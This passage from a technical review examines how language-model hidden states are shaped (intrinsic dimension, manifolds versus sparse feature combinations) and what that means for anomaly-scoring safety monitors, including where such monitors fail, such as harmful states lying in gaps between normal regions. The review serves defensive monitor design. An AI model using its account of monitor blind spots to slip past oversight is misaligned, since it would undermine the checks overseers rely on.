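Mabrok also reports that the intrinsic dimension is only 1 to 3% of the ambient dimension. This percentage provides little information about the hidden states, because the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changes from model to model. The percentage falls from about 2.5% in the small models to about 1% in the larger ones mainly because the larger ones have more coordinates.

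*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* distinguishes the dimension of the residual stream after a layer from the dimension of the MLP output that the layer adds to the stream. The first is the relevant one for a monitor that reads hidden states. The rise and fall in dimension was clearest in the MLP outputs, while the residual stream's dimension changed more smoothly and often only rose or only fell. The rise and fall also appeared only on tasks where the model did clearly better than chance. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the estimate at the last layer, so the dimension measured for the same questions can depend on how the prompt presents them. A reference set of bare questions might therefore poorly describe the hidden states from heavily formatted prompts.

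Anderson's range of 15 to 25 was measured on questions, although it is meant to describe reasoning. The study recorded more than 25,000 written chains of reasoning, but by default it computed the intrinsic dimension from the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The states also come from the final layer, so they are hard to compare with the mid-network peaks in other studies. Schulte and Rügamer left the final layer out of most of their plots because the model applies a rescaling step only there, which changes the vectors drastically.

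The same states have much larger linear dimensions. Anderson counts the straight directions that account for 95% of the variance and finds 237 for science questions and 501 for mathematics questions in the 8-billion-parameter model, and 235 and 501 in the larger model. For legal questions, the count falls from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, which Anderson interprets as a reorganisation of legal reasoning. The count is exactly 501 in three of the eight conditions, which looks more like a limit in the computation than a coincidence. The number of prompts also limits the count. The code dataset has 164 prompts, whose states can span at most 163 directions once the mean is subtracted. Still, the gap between about 20 and several hundred is large enough to matter, because a monitor that describes the normal region by its main straight directions would have to keep hundreds of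 them.

The hidden states of ordinary text may not have a single dimension. Osman and colleagues showed that an estimate can describe variation among passages that end in the same word or differences between final words, and that random passages mix the two cases. If 5% of 10,000 passages end in "the", each of those 500 states can have 128 neighbours that also end in "the", while a passage that ends in a rare word has neighbours with other endings. Cheng and colleagues did not control how their passages ended, so their averages probably combine both kinds of variation.

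The mid-network peak is still there despite this problem, since Osman and colleagues found it whether the variety of final words was low or high. The second peak is less certain. In their data, a sharp late peak appeared when the number of final words was close to the point where one kind of variation gives way to the other. They attribute this peak to a change in which neighbours the estimator compares, and warn against reading it as a property of the model. Cheng and colleagues did not investigate what caused their second peak, and a mixture of common and rare final words may have contributed to it.

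The dimensions that Viswanathan and colleagues measured for the token clouds of single prompts are not comparable with any of these figures. Token clouds of single prompts also change differently across the layers. Schulte and Rügamer point out that in Llama the tokens of one prompt point in increasingly similar directions, whereas the average similarity between the last tokens of different prompts hardly changes.

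### How far the measurements reach

The largest model in the table has 70 billion parameters, and Anderson measured only its final layer. The largest language model measured layer by layer has 12 billion. None of these studies includes a frontier model (one of the most capable systems of its time) or the largest Llama 3 model, whose weights anyone can download.

The trend with size is too inconsistent to predict the dimension of a much larger model, so a developer who wants to monitor one would have to measure it. In the protein models, the peak dimension rose from 20 to 32 as the number of parameters grew almost a hundredfold. Mabrok's TwoNN peaks rose only slightly within each model family, from 19.2 to 20.2 in GPT-2, from 19.5 to 20.9 in OPT and from 21.7 to 22.1 in Pythia. The maximum-likelihood peaks of the same models rose by three or four. Anderson found the same range of 15 to 25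 at both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

### A theorem against rising dimension

Schulte and Rügamer's main objection concerns the rise in the early layers. It relies on the fact that nearly every operation in a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a fixed number $L$ such that the operation never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of $L$. Multiplying by a matrix, adding a correction to the residual stream and rescaling a vector as these networks do are all Lipschitz, and so is any sequence of such steps. Standard attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large, but it is on any bounded set, and Schulte and Rügamer restrict the theorem to such a set where necessary.

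A Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension. Suppose the map $f$ takes $x$ to $y$, and let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the distributions of points before and after it. Everything within distance $\rho$ of $x$ ends up within distance $L\rho$ of $y$, so the second ball has at least as much probability as the first:

$$\nu(B(y, L\rho)) \ge \mu(B(x,\rho))$$

Take logarithms and divide both sides by $\log(L\rho)$. For small $\rho$ this is a negative number, so the inequality reverses:

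$$\frac{\log \nu(B(y,L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)} \le \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log L + \log \rho}$$

As $\rho$ shrinks, $\log L$ becomes negligible beside $\log \rho$. The left side tends to the dimension after the map and the right side to the dimension before it, so

$$d_\nu(y) \le d_\mu(x)$$

If each layer is Lipschitz, the true dimension of the hidden states can fall from one layer to the next but cannot rise. Similarly, you can flatten a block into a sheet, but you can't turn a sheet into a solid block by folding or stretching it.

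Schulte and Rügamer repeated the measurement with 10,000 Wikipedia passages on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and the Gride estimates increased in the early layers of all three. Researchers often accept that these estimates are too low but still use them to compare layers, because they assume the error is similar everywhere. Schulte and Rügamer reply that an estimator with a consistent error would still get the direction of change right. They conclude that the estimates do not indicate the true dimension even in relative terms.

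They also considered whether the data might lie on several manifolds instead of one. The theorem uses only the points near $x$, so it applies to each manifold separately. As a check, they estimated the dimension for single categories of images in convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, and these estimates rose as well.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares the input of a map with its output. A language model layer maps the hidden states at all positions to new hidden states at all positions, but the measurements cover only the last token's state. Because attention brings in information from earlier positions, two prompts can have identical last-token states before a layer and different ones after it. This means no function maps the last-token states before a layer to those after it, so the theorem does not apply to the measurements.

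Suppose a prompt has only two positions, each with a single coordinate. The state at the first position is a number $x$ between 0 and 1 that varies from prompt to prompt, and the state at the last position is always 5. An attention step copies $x$ and adds it to the last position:

$$(x,\ 5) \longrightarrow (x,\ 5 + x)$$

The whole prompt has one degree of freedom both before and after the step, as the theorem requires, while the last position has none before the step and one after it.

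The same happens with real prompts. If the prompts all end in a full stop, their last-token states start at a single point, at least in models such as Llama, Mistral and Pythia that do not add a positional encoding to the token embedding. After the first attention step, the states differ according to the text before the full stop, and later layers can add more information from that text.

Some published measurements already use prompts that all end in the same token. One task in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* consists of sums in a fixed format, such as "What is 12 plus 7?", always followed by "A:". In trained Pythia models, the estimated dimension still peaks in the middle of the network. Osman and colleagues collected 10,000 passages that all end in the same noun, and the mid-layer peak also appears in their low-variety data. The effect is only partial in natural text.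 Their preposition set has about 43 different final words, so its last-token states begin at roughly 43 points and spread out from there.

This objection is a deduction from how attention works, not a published rebuttal. Schulte and Rügamer mention that a last-token state depends on all earlier positions, and they give this as a reason for studying last-token states. In their appendix on attention, they consider only whether attention is Lipschitz. They do not discuss what the dependence means for the theorem anywhere in the paper.

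The theorem does limit the dimension of last-token states, but the limit is loose. Selecting one position from a prompt is itself a Lipschitz map. For prompts of a fixed length, it follows that

$$d(\text{last token after layer } \ell) \;\le\; d(\text{all positions after layer } \ell) \;\le\; d(\text{all positions before layer 1})$$

In Llama 3 8B, the full set of states for a 20-token prompt has 81,920 coordinates, so the right-hand side could be far above any estimate in the table. To test the theorem fairly on a language model, someone would have to estimate the dimension of these full sets at successive layers.

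Averaging over positions, as Valeriani and colleagues do, creates the same gap, because the average before a layer does not determine the average after it. Measuring MLP outputs also creates this gap, because each MLP also depends on the rest of the residual stream. Schulte and Rügamer's work on vision transformers has it too, because they record the state of a special token that the model adds to every image, and this token starts from the same vector each time.

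The true dimension of last-token states can rise across layers, but that doesn't make the estimated peak accurate. Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator should, at a minimum, never show an increase across layers. For last-token states, this rule would reject a perfectly accurate estimator whenever the true dimension rises.

The theorem does apply to their convolutional networks, where each measurement covers the output of a whole layer. Even there, a rising estimate can reflect a real change in the data's shape. A sheet of paper 0.1 millimetres thick is three-dimensional, but at a scale of centimetres it looks two-dimensional. A map that stretches its thickness a thousandfold turns it into a block 10 centimetres thick. The exact dimension is 3 before and after, as the theorem requires, but an estimate at the scale of centimetres correctly rises from 2 to 3. A layer that amplifies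 small differences between inputs could raise the estimate in the same way.

### Dimension zero

Schulte and Rügamer's other formal result is that the set of all possible hidden states has dimension zero. This holds at every layer, whichever positions are measured. They do not extend the result to images. They argue that light varies continuously and that pixels take a finite number of values only because of the limits of recording, whereas there are no intermediate values between two words.

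The result is correct, but it concerns distances smaller than the gaps between the hidden states of all possible prompts, which no experiment can measure and a monitor does not use. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ possible 20-token prompts, and a sample of 10,000 contains no information about distances that small.

It also removes the contradiction that the theorem is supposed to show. If the true dimension is zero at every layer, the theorem implies only that zero is no greater than zero. A more informative result about a language model requires treating its hidden states as samples from a continuous distribution, and then the dependence on earlier positions matters.

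### What the estimates follow

Since the estimators use ratios of neighbour distances, Schulte and Rügamer looked at the distances themselves. In the three language models, the distances between last-token states grow from layer to layer. In the early layers, near and far neighbours move away by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios towards 1 and raises the estimates. For example, if every state had its nearest neighbour at distance 1.00 and its second nearest at 1.10, TwoNN would give a dimension of 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances would raise the estimate to 20.5. In later layers, the far neighbours move away slightly faster than the near ones, so the estimates fall.

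This explains the profile only in part, because any estimator built on these ratios must follow them, and it leaves open why the distances change as they do. Schulte and Rügamer rule out the ambient dimension as the cause, because it is 4,096 at every layer. They also rule out the angles between hidden states, because the average cosine similarity stays at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia, apart from changes at the last layer. The vectors do get longer as the neighbour distances grow, but this could explain the rise only if the vectors grew unevenly, since multiplying every vector by the same number leaves all the ratios unchanged.

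They therefore measured how evenly the variance spreads over straight directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction and $p_i$ is its share of the total, the von Neumann entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

When $D$ directions have equal variance, $S = \log D$, so $e^S$ is another measure of linear dimension. In the earlier example, where one direction has half the variance and 100 others share the rest, $e^S$ is 20, compared with a participation ratio of about 4 and a 90% count of 81.

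In all three language models, the entropy rises and falls across the layers much as the Gride estimate does. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar match in vision transformers and convolutional networks. They suggest interpreting the published profiles as changes in how variance spreads over linear directions, not as changes in intrinsic dimension.

The match is an observation about these networks, and the earlier curve with 100 coordinates shows that it does not hold in general. The two measures also differ greatly in size on real hidden states, if Anderson's linear counts of several hundred are a guide. The profiles are probably similar because both measures respond to the same event. When a layer adds information about the context to the last token, hidden states that were close together separate in many directions at once. This spreads the variance more evenly and brings the neighbour ratios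 closer to 1.

### A description at one scale

The designer of a monitor needs to know how quickly the number of normal states in the reference set grows with distance, over the distances the monitor will use to judge new states. Dimension estimates describe this growth. If the local estimate is 20, a ball with a 10% larger radius contains about 6.7 times as many normal states. If it is 10, the ball contains about 2.6 times as many. Over the distances that the estimator covers, this can be a useful description whether or not the states lie on a smooth manifold, and the designer does not need the exact dimension of the set of possible hidden states.

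For a safety monitor, the size of the dimension estimate matters more than the dispute over the peak, because a monitor usually works at a layer chosen in advance and does not compare dimensions across layers. Having too few points tends to lower the estimate, so the true dimension could be considerably higher than the 20 or 25 estimated from a few thousand prompts. The evidence therefore supports a limited form of Premise 1: at the distances between a few thousand typical prompts, hidden states from similar sources vary in far fewer ways than their number of coordinates would allow.

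Published estimates of dimension also cannot replace a measurement on the monitor's own data, because the estimate can change with the final words, the prompt format or the number of examples. A designer would have to estimate the dimension at the layer and position the monitor reads, using prompts like those it will receive, and check how the estimate changes as the reference set grows.

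## One smooth manifold, several pieces, or sparse combinations of directions

Hidden states with an estimated dimension of 20 could lie on a single 20-dimensional manifold or on many pieces of different dimensions, or each state could combine a few directions from a very large set. Which of these is true determines which unfamiliar states a monitor should count as normal.

### A wire through a sheet of paper

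A sheet of paper and a straight wire pushed through it together form a low-dimensional set that is not a manifold. No neighbourhood of the point where they meet looks like flat space, however small it is. Removing that point splits the neighbourhood into three parts: two bits of wire and the paper around the hole. Removing a point from a line leaves two parts, and removing one from a plane leaves one.

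A union of manifolds is a set of points made up of several manifolds, possibly of different dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer consider unions whose pieces do not touch, and cite evidence that images of different categories form such pieces, with different estimated dimensions. By one standard definition, a union's dimension is that of its highest-dimensional piece, so a single figure for the whole set can leave out the lower dimensions of other pieces.

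A stratified space is made up of manifolds called strata, joined so that the edge of each stratum consists of strata of lower dimension. In the example, the meeting point has dimension 0, the two halves of the wire have dimension 1 and the rest of the paper has dimension 2. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024), by Michael Robinson, Sourya Dey and Shauna Sweet, argues that the tokens of language models lie on a stratified manifold rather than an ordinary one.

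### Counting tokens in a growing ball

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) developed a statistical test for such irregularities and applied it to token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. They could not use the test of Fefferman and colleagues because it does not give values for key constants.

Robinson and colleagues test the manifold hypothesis at a token by counting the tokens within distance $r$ of it. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the count $N(r)$ grows as $r^d$, so a plot of $\log N$ against $\log r$ is a straight line with slope $d$. A change in slope at a radius smaller than the manifold's reach is evidence against a manifold, and they reject the hypothesis at that token when the change is significant at the 0.001 level.

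They also test a more permissive hypothesis, which they call a fibre bundle. A long, narrow ribbon is an example. Inside a ball much smaller than the ribbon's width, the area grows as $r^2$. Once the ball is much larger than the width, the area grows only as $r$, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. In general, let $T$ be the whole set and $S$ the lower-dimensional manifold that remains if one ignores the small-scale variation. Their first theorem gives the volume inside the ball as

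$$V(r) = \begin{cases} O\!\left(r^{\dim T}\right) & \text{if } r \le \rho \\ V(\rho) + O\!\left((r-\rho)^{\dim S}\right) & \text{if } r \ge \rho \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the radius at which the ball outgrows the small-scale variation. Because $S$ has the lower dimension, they expect the slope to fall as the ball grows. A significant rise therefore rejects the fibre bundle too, and they look for one at smaller and at larger radii.

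The wire and the paper produce such a rise. Suppose the wire has 100 points per unit of length, the paper has 1,000 per unit of area, and the ball is centred on the wire, 0.5 units above the paper. The ball contains 50 points at a radius of 0.25 and 100 at a radius of 0.5, so the slope is 1. At a radius of 1 it reaches the paper and contains about 2,560 points, which raises the slope to 4.7. Between radii of 1 and 2 the slope falls to about 2.3, close to the paper's dimension.

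The table gives Robinson and colleagues' results for four models. The last two columns show the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the local dimensions.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected (smaller, larger radii) | Local dimension, smaller radii | Local dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
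| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 | 8, 11, 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

### How much the rejections prove

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at about 0.1% of tokens in each model. Without a correction for multiple testing, chance alone would produce about that many rejections. At the 0.001 level, 50,257 tests on a perfectly smooth set would produce about 50 false rejections, and 32,016 tests would produce about 32. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even if the p-values were uncorrected, the smallest one in each model, between $5 \times 10^{-9}$ and $3 \times 10^{-7}$, would be unlikely to arise by chance. At least a few of the irregularities are therefore probably real, if the test's other assumptions hold.

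The remaining 99.9% of tokens are not evidence for a manifold. Robinson and colleagues stress that a failure to reject is uninformative, because the data near a token may be too sparse to reveal a change in slope.

A rejection does not prove that the set is singular either (that it has a point like the one where the wire meets the paper). The test is valid only at radii below the reach, which Robinson and colleagues chose by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a sharply bending manifold could still fit the tokens. Uneven density could also explain a rejection. On a flat map of towns, a growing circle centred on a village takes in many more people once it reaches the nearest city, so the slope rises even though the map is two-dimensional everywhere. The theorem avoids this problem only at very small radii, where real vocabularies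 have few tokens.

Robinson and colleagues also argue from how widely the local dimension varies, and this evidence covers far more tokens. In Mistral, a quarter of the small-radius estimates are 9 or less and another quarter are 220 or more, which is hard to reconcile with a manifold of one fixed dimension. But some of these figures cannot be measurements of dimension. For Llemma, all three quartiles equal the ambient dimension of 4,096. If the dimension were 4,096, increasing the radius by 0.25 per cent would multiply the number of tokens within it by about 28,000, a factor nearly as large as the whole vocabulary. The slope must therefore come from a tiny range of radii.

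They suggest that words with several meanings may cause irregularities, and the tokens that fail the fibre bundle test include "affect" and "monitor", which can be nouns or verbs. But Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies and quite different irregular tokens. Since "monitor" is equally ambiguous in both models, training must strongly affect where the irregularities appear.

The test's main limitation for monitoring is that it covers only input embeddings. Monitors usually use hidden states from later layers, after attention has added context.

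### Do irregularities reach the output?

Robinson and colleagues argue that context, however long, does not remove the irregularities. A sequence of $w$ tokens is a point in the product $T^w$, which has one copy of $T$ for each position. If $T$ has parts of dimension 1 and 2, then the space of 20-token sequences has parts of every dimension from 20 to 40.

The proof of the general case uses a lemma implying that if $T$ is not a manifold, $T^{w-1}$ and $T^w$ cannot both be manifolds. The lemma is false for some spaces. In the 1950s, R. H. Bing constructed a non-manifold whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Such examples are very contrived and do not affect the argument for sets whose dimension varies from place to place.

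Their second theorem gives conditions under which $T^w$ survives in the model's output. Let $d$ be the dimension of a smooth manifold that contains all the token embeddings, $\ell$ the ambient dimension and $m$ the number of output tokens collected. The conditions are

$$m > \frac{2wd}{\ell} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w \ge m$$

The first condition ensures that the output space is large enough. The input has at most $wd$ degrees of freedom, and the output provides $m\ell$ numbers. A typical map from a set into a space with more than twice the set's dimension does not make the set cross itself. When both conditions hold, a generic transformer embeds $T^w$ in its output. The transformer can stretch and bend the set, but it cannot merge two of its points or smooth out a point where a wire meets a sheet.

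Mistral has a context window of 4,096 tokens and a median small-radius dimension of 48, so it needs 97 output tokens. Pythia needs 217. GPT-2 would need 1,038 and Llemma 8,193, more than their context windows allow. With the larger-radius dimensions, all four models meet the conditions.

The median can understate the dimension needed, because a manifold that contains every token must have at least the dimension of the highest-dimensional part. The theorem holds for "generic" transformers, meaning almost every possible one, but training does not choose a transformer at random, so a trained model could be an exception. The test also cannot distinguish a singularity from a sharp bend, which an embedding of this kind can straighten. Unless the rejected tokens are true singularities, the theorem does not show that their irregularities persist.

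The guarantee is also weak for a single position. With $m = 1$ and $d = 48$, it covers Mistral prompts of at most 42 tokens. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis describes hidden states without assuming a surface. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims: every concept has its own one-dimensional direction, and a hidden state is a sum of a few of these directions. Researchers call the represented concepts features. In symbols,

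$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features in any given text.

A layer may represent many more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), experiments with toy networks show that superposition occurs in at least some situations. It is possible because a 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in this space is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

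Suppose 50 features with random directions are active at strength 1. A later layer can read one of them by taking the dot product of $h$ with its direction. The result is 1 plus interference from the other 49 features, typically about 0.11. If 10,000 features were active, the interference would be about 1.6, larger than the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

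A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to recover these directions from recorded hidden states. It multiplies a hidden state by a matrix $E$ and sets negative results to zero, which gives a long list $a$ of feature strengths. It then multiplies $a$ by a second matrix $D$, whose columns are the directions in its dictionary, to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - Da \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0, \qquad a = \text{ReLU}(Eh)$$

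The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state, and the second counts the active features. Gradient-based training cannot use a count, so in practice researchers replace it with a smoother penalty.

If the hypothesis is right, hidden states form a stratified space, made of many pieces. The states that share a set of 50 active features fill a 50-dimensional piece, and a dictionary of 100,000 features has about $10^{185}$ such sets. Pieces meet where the strength of a feature falls to zero. Each piece is low-dimensional, but together they can spread over all 4,096 dimensions. A strongly curved manifold also has a low local dimension and a high linear dimension, so the dimension estimates for language models are consistent with both pictures.

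A dot product might not be enough to read some features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes linear superposition, in which a linear decoder can recover a feature to a set accuracy, from non-linear superposition, in which only a more complex decoder can. A supervised linear probe could miss a harmful concept held in non-linear superposition, even if it was trained on plenty of labelled examples.

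### Curves for single concepts

Engels and colleagues dispute the claim that every concept has a single direction. They grouped similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and rebuilt hidden states from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this produced circles on which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century appear in order. Mistral 7B has circles for days and months. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, since the horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation can split it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

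They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In Mistral and Llama 3 8B, they changed a state's position on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a clear shape is not evidence that a model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues found few other shapes they could interpret, and they do not know whether more exist.

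Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, combine sparse sums with curved concepts:

$$h(x) = \sum_{f \in F(x)} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the set of features present in the text $x$, and $\rho_f(x)$ is the strength of feature $f$. The direction $v_f(x)$ can now vary within the feature's own small subspace. For a weekday feature, it would point to a different place on the circle for each day. If the direction never changes, the formula reduces to the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

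They also explain why a model might represent a one-dimensional quantity as a curve through several dimensions. The next layer takes in hidden states largely through weighted sums. If the quantity lies along a simple arc, a weighted sum can recover its value but few other functions of it. If the curve passes through about $p+2$ dimensions, a weighted sum can compute any polynomial of degree $p$ of the quantity.

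In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied such a curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last break. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variance. Replacing a hidden state with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

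The same curve can also be described using sparse features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. For most counts, two of the features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. The ten directions reconstruct all 150 averages closely, with slight kinks. A curved manifold and a sparse set of directions can therefore describe the same states.

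An idealised shape may fit only part of such a curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that a helix fitted to the base model's character-count states had an $R^2$ of only 0.18 over 20 to 300 characters.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) looked for curves that represent a model's estimates rather than a property of the text. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution well. The hidden states traced one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and another as the standard deviation varied.

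They then tried to move final-layer states from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Moving halfway along the straight line towards the states for 700 took the states off the curve and made the predictions much too spread out, which shows that the average of two normal hidden states can be abnormal. Following the curve kept the spread much closer to its original value.

Even points on a fitted curve may not correspond to anything in real text. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the weekday circle, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the state slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while the days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar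 size. Moving a state halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours.

Gupta and colleagues also analysed 32,799 web excerpts that end in a weekday. The states for each day typically lay 0.65 circle radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven resulting states. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and left seven separate clusters. So the preceding text mostly moves all seven states together, and ordinary text does not fill the arcs between them. However, weekdays are discrete, and a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

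### What each picture means for a monitor

None of these experiments tests the shape of all normal hidden states at a middle layer. A single smooth manifold has the least support, since the local dimension varies among token embeddings and even the weekday circle appears to be seven clusters. The evidence for sparse combinations is more direct, because researchers have changed individual features and seen the predicted effect on the output. But this evidence covers only a few concepts, mostly numbers or dates.

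A monitor based on the one-manifold assumption fits a single smooth surface to the reference set and scores a new state by its distance from that surface. If the normal states form several separate pieces, the surface has to bridge the gaps between them, and states in the gaps will score as normal. The monitor would miss a harmful request whose state falls in a gap.

A monitor can instead fit a separate model to each region, with its own centre, dimension and threshold. The gaps between regions then fall outside the normal set, but each model has only part of the reference data. With 10,000 examples and 500 regions, each region has an average of 20 examples, which span at most 19 directions. The regions may also overlap. Gupta and colleagues separated the weekdays clearly only when they ran the model on seven versions of every excerpt, which would take a lot of compute for a monitor that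 has to check every conversation.

If hidden states are sparse combinations of directions, the monitor checks which directions are active together. For example, the features for character counts of about 45 and about 120 are each common, but a state with both strongly active would be abnormal. Similarly, a harmful request might combine familiar concepts that rarely occur together in safe text.

The number of possible combinations makes this check difficult. A dictionary of 100,000 features has about five billion pairs. A state with 50 active features contains 1,225 of them, so 10,000 reference states can cover at most 0.25% of all pairs. Many harmless states will contain a pair absent from the reference states, so the monitor cannot flag every unseen pair. It must estimate which unseen combinations are plausible, for example by grouping related features or by comparing each state only with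 similar ones. Chen and colleagues' detector also relies on sparsity, but only locally.

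## From a model of normal hidden states to an anomaly score

Each formula for an anomaly score implies a different shape for the normal region. A designer builds the monitor in five steps:

1. Choose the layer and token position to read.
2. Record the hidden states of the safe reference set at that point.
3. Fit a description of where those states lie.
4. Score each new state by how badly it fits the description.
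5. Set the threshold at a quantile of the scores of safe examples left out of the fit.

### Choosing the layer and the safe data

The best layer for anomaly scoring differs between models. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted an anomaly score at every layer of three older language models and checked how often the faulty sentence in a pair scored higher than the correct one. Layer 9 of 12 did best in BERT, layer 11 in RoBERTa and layer 6 in XLNet, and accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer of all three. This comparison required faulty sentences to test on, so a designer with no unsafe examples has to choose a layer by general reasoning instead.

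Chen and colleagues chose middle-to-late layers in each network, such as layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. They expected these layers to come after safety-relevant features form but before the hidden state narrows towards predicting the next word. They read the hidden state at the last token of the model's response, so their monitor scores how the model responded to a request, but only after the response is complete.

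Their reference set has about 206,000 states per model, drawn from mathematics, code, general instructions and the safe parts of the test benchmarks. It includes the model's correct refusals of attacks, so a refused attack counts as normal. They fitted each score on 80% of the states and held out the rest. A much smaller set can be enough for a smaller model. Li and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 sentences, or 15,000 token vectors, for hidden states with 768 coordinates.

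### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance describes the normal states by their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)} = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{\lambda_i}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the displacement of $h$ from the mean along the $i$-th principal direction, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the normal states in that direction. The score therefore measures every displacement in standard deviations. States with the same score form an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions where normal states vary a lot and thin where they hardly vary.

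Suppose the variances in three directions are 100, 1 and 0.01, so the standard deviations are 10, 1 and 0.1. A shift of 10 along the first direction scores 1, while a shift of 1 along the third scores 10. Ordinary distance would rank them in the opposite order.

If the normal states follow a Gaussian distribution, a state with a higher Mahalanobis distance is always less probable. Li and colleagues give the squared distance as twice the negative log-likelihood plus a constant. They chose the Gaussian because it requires the fewest assumptions beyond a fixed mean and covariance, although they cite evidence that hidden states do not always follow it.

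Several studies of images suggest that anomalies show up in the directions where normal data varies least. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that unusual and adversarial images varied more than ordinary ones even in these directions, although the directions were not critical for classifying images. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) found that they were the ones needed to tell normal images from anomalous ones. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) proposes keeping only the directions with the smallest variance. There is less evidence for language models, but *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in how hidden states change from one layer to the next.

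### Off the surface or far along it

A bead can be in an unusual place because it has come off its wire, or because it has slid to a part of the wire where beads are rare. The simplest way to separate these cases for hidden states is to treat the first $r$ principal directions as a flat surface. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, call this surface the benign manifold. If the columns of $U_r$ are the $r$ directions, the nearest point on the surface and the distance to it are

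$$\hat h = \mu + U_r U_r^\top (h-\mu), \qquad s_{\text{res}}(h) = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert$$

This residual is zero everywhere on the surface, however far the state is from the mean. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a score that does the reverse: a Mahalanobis distance along the top principal directions only, which ignores the residual. The full Mahalanobis distance combines both kinds of deviation:

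$$d(h)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_{i \le r} \frac{z_i^2}{\lambda_i}}_{\text{rarity along the surface}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i > r} \frac{z_i^2}{\lambda_i}}_{\text{departure from the surface}}$$

The table applies the three scores to the earlier example, with the first two axes as the surface.

| Shift from the mean | Full Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance along the surface | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
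| 10 along the first axis | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 along the first axis | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 along the third axis | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 along the third axis | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The full distance gives the same score to a shift of 50 along the first axis and a shift of 0.5 along the third, although only the shift along the third axis leaves the surface.

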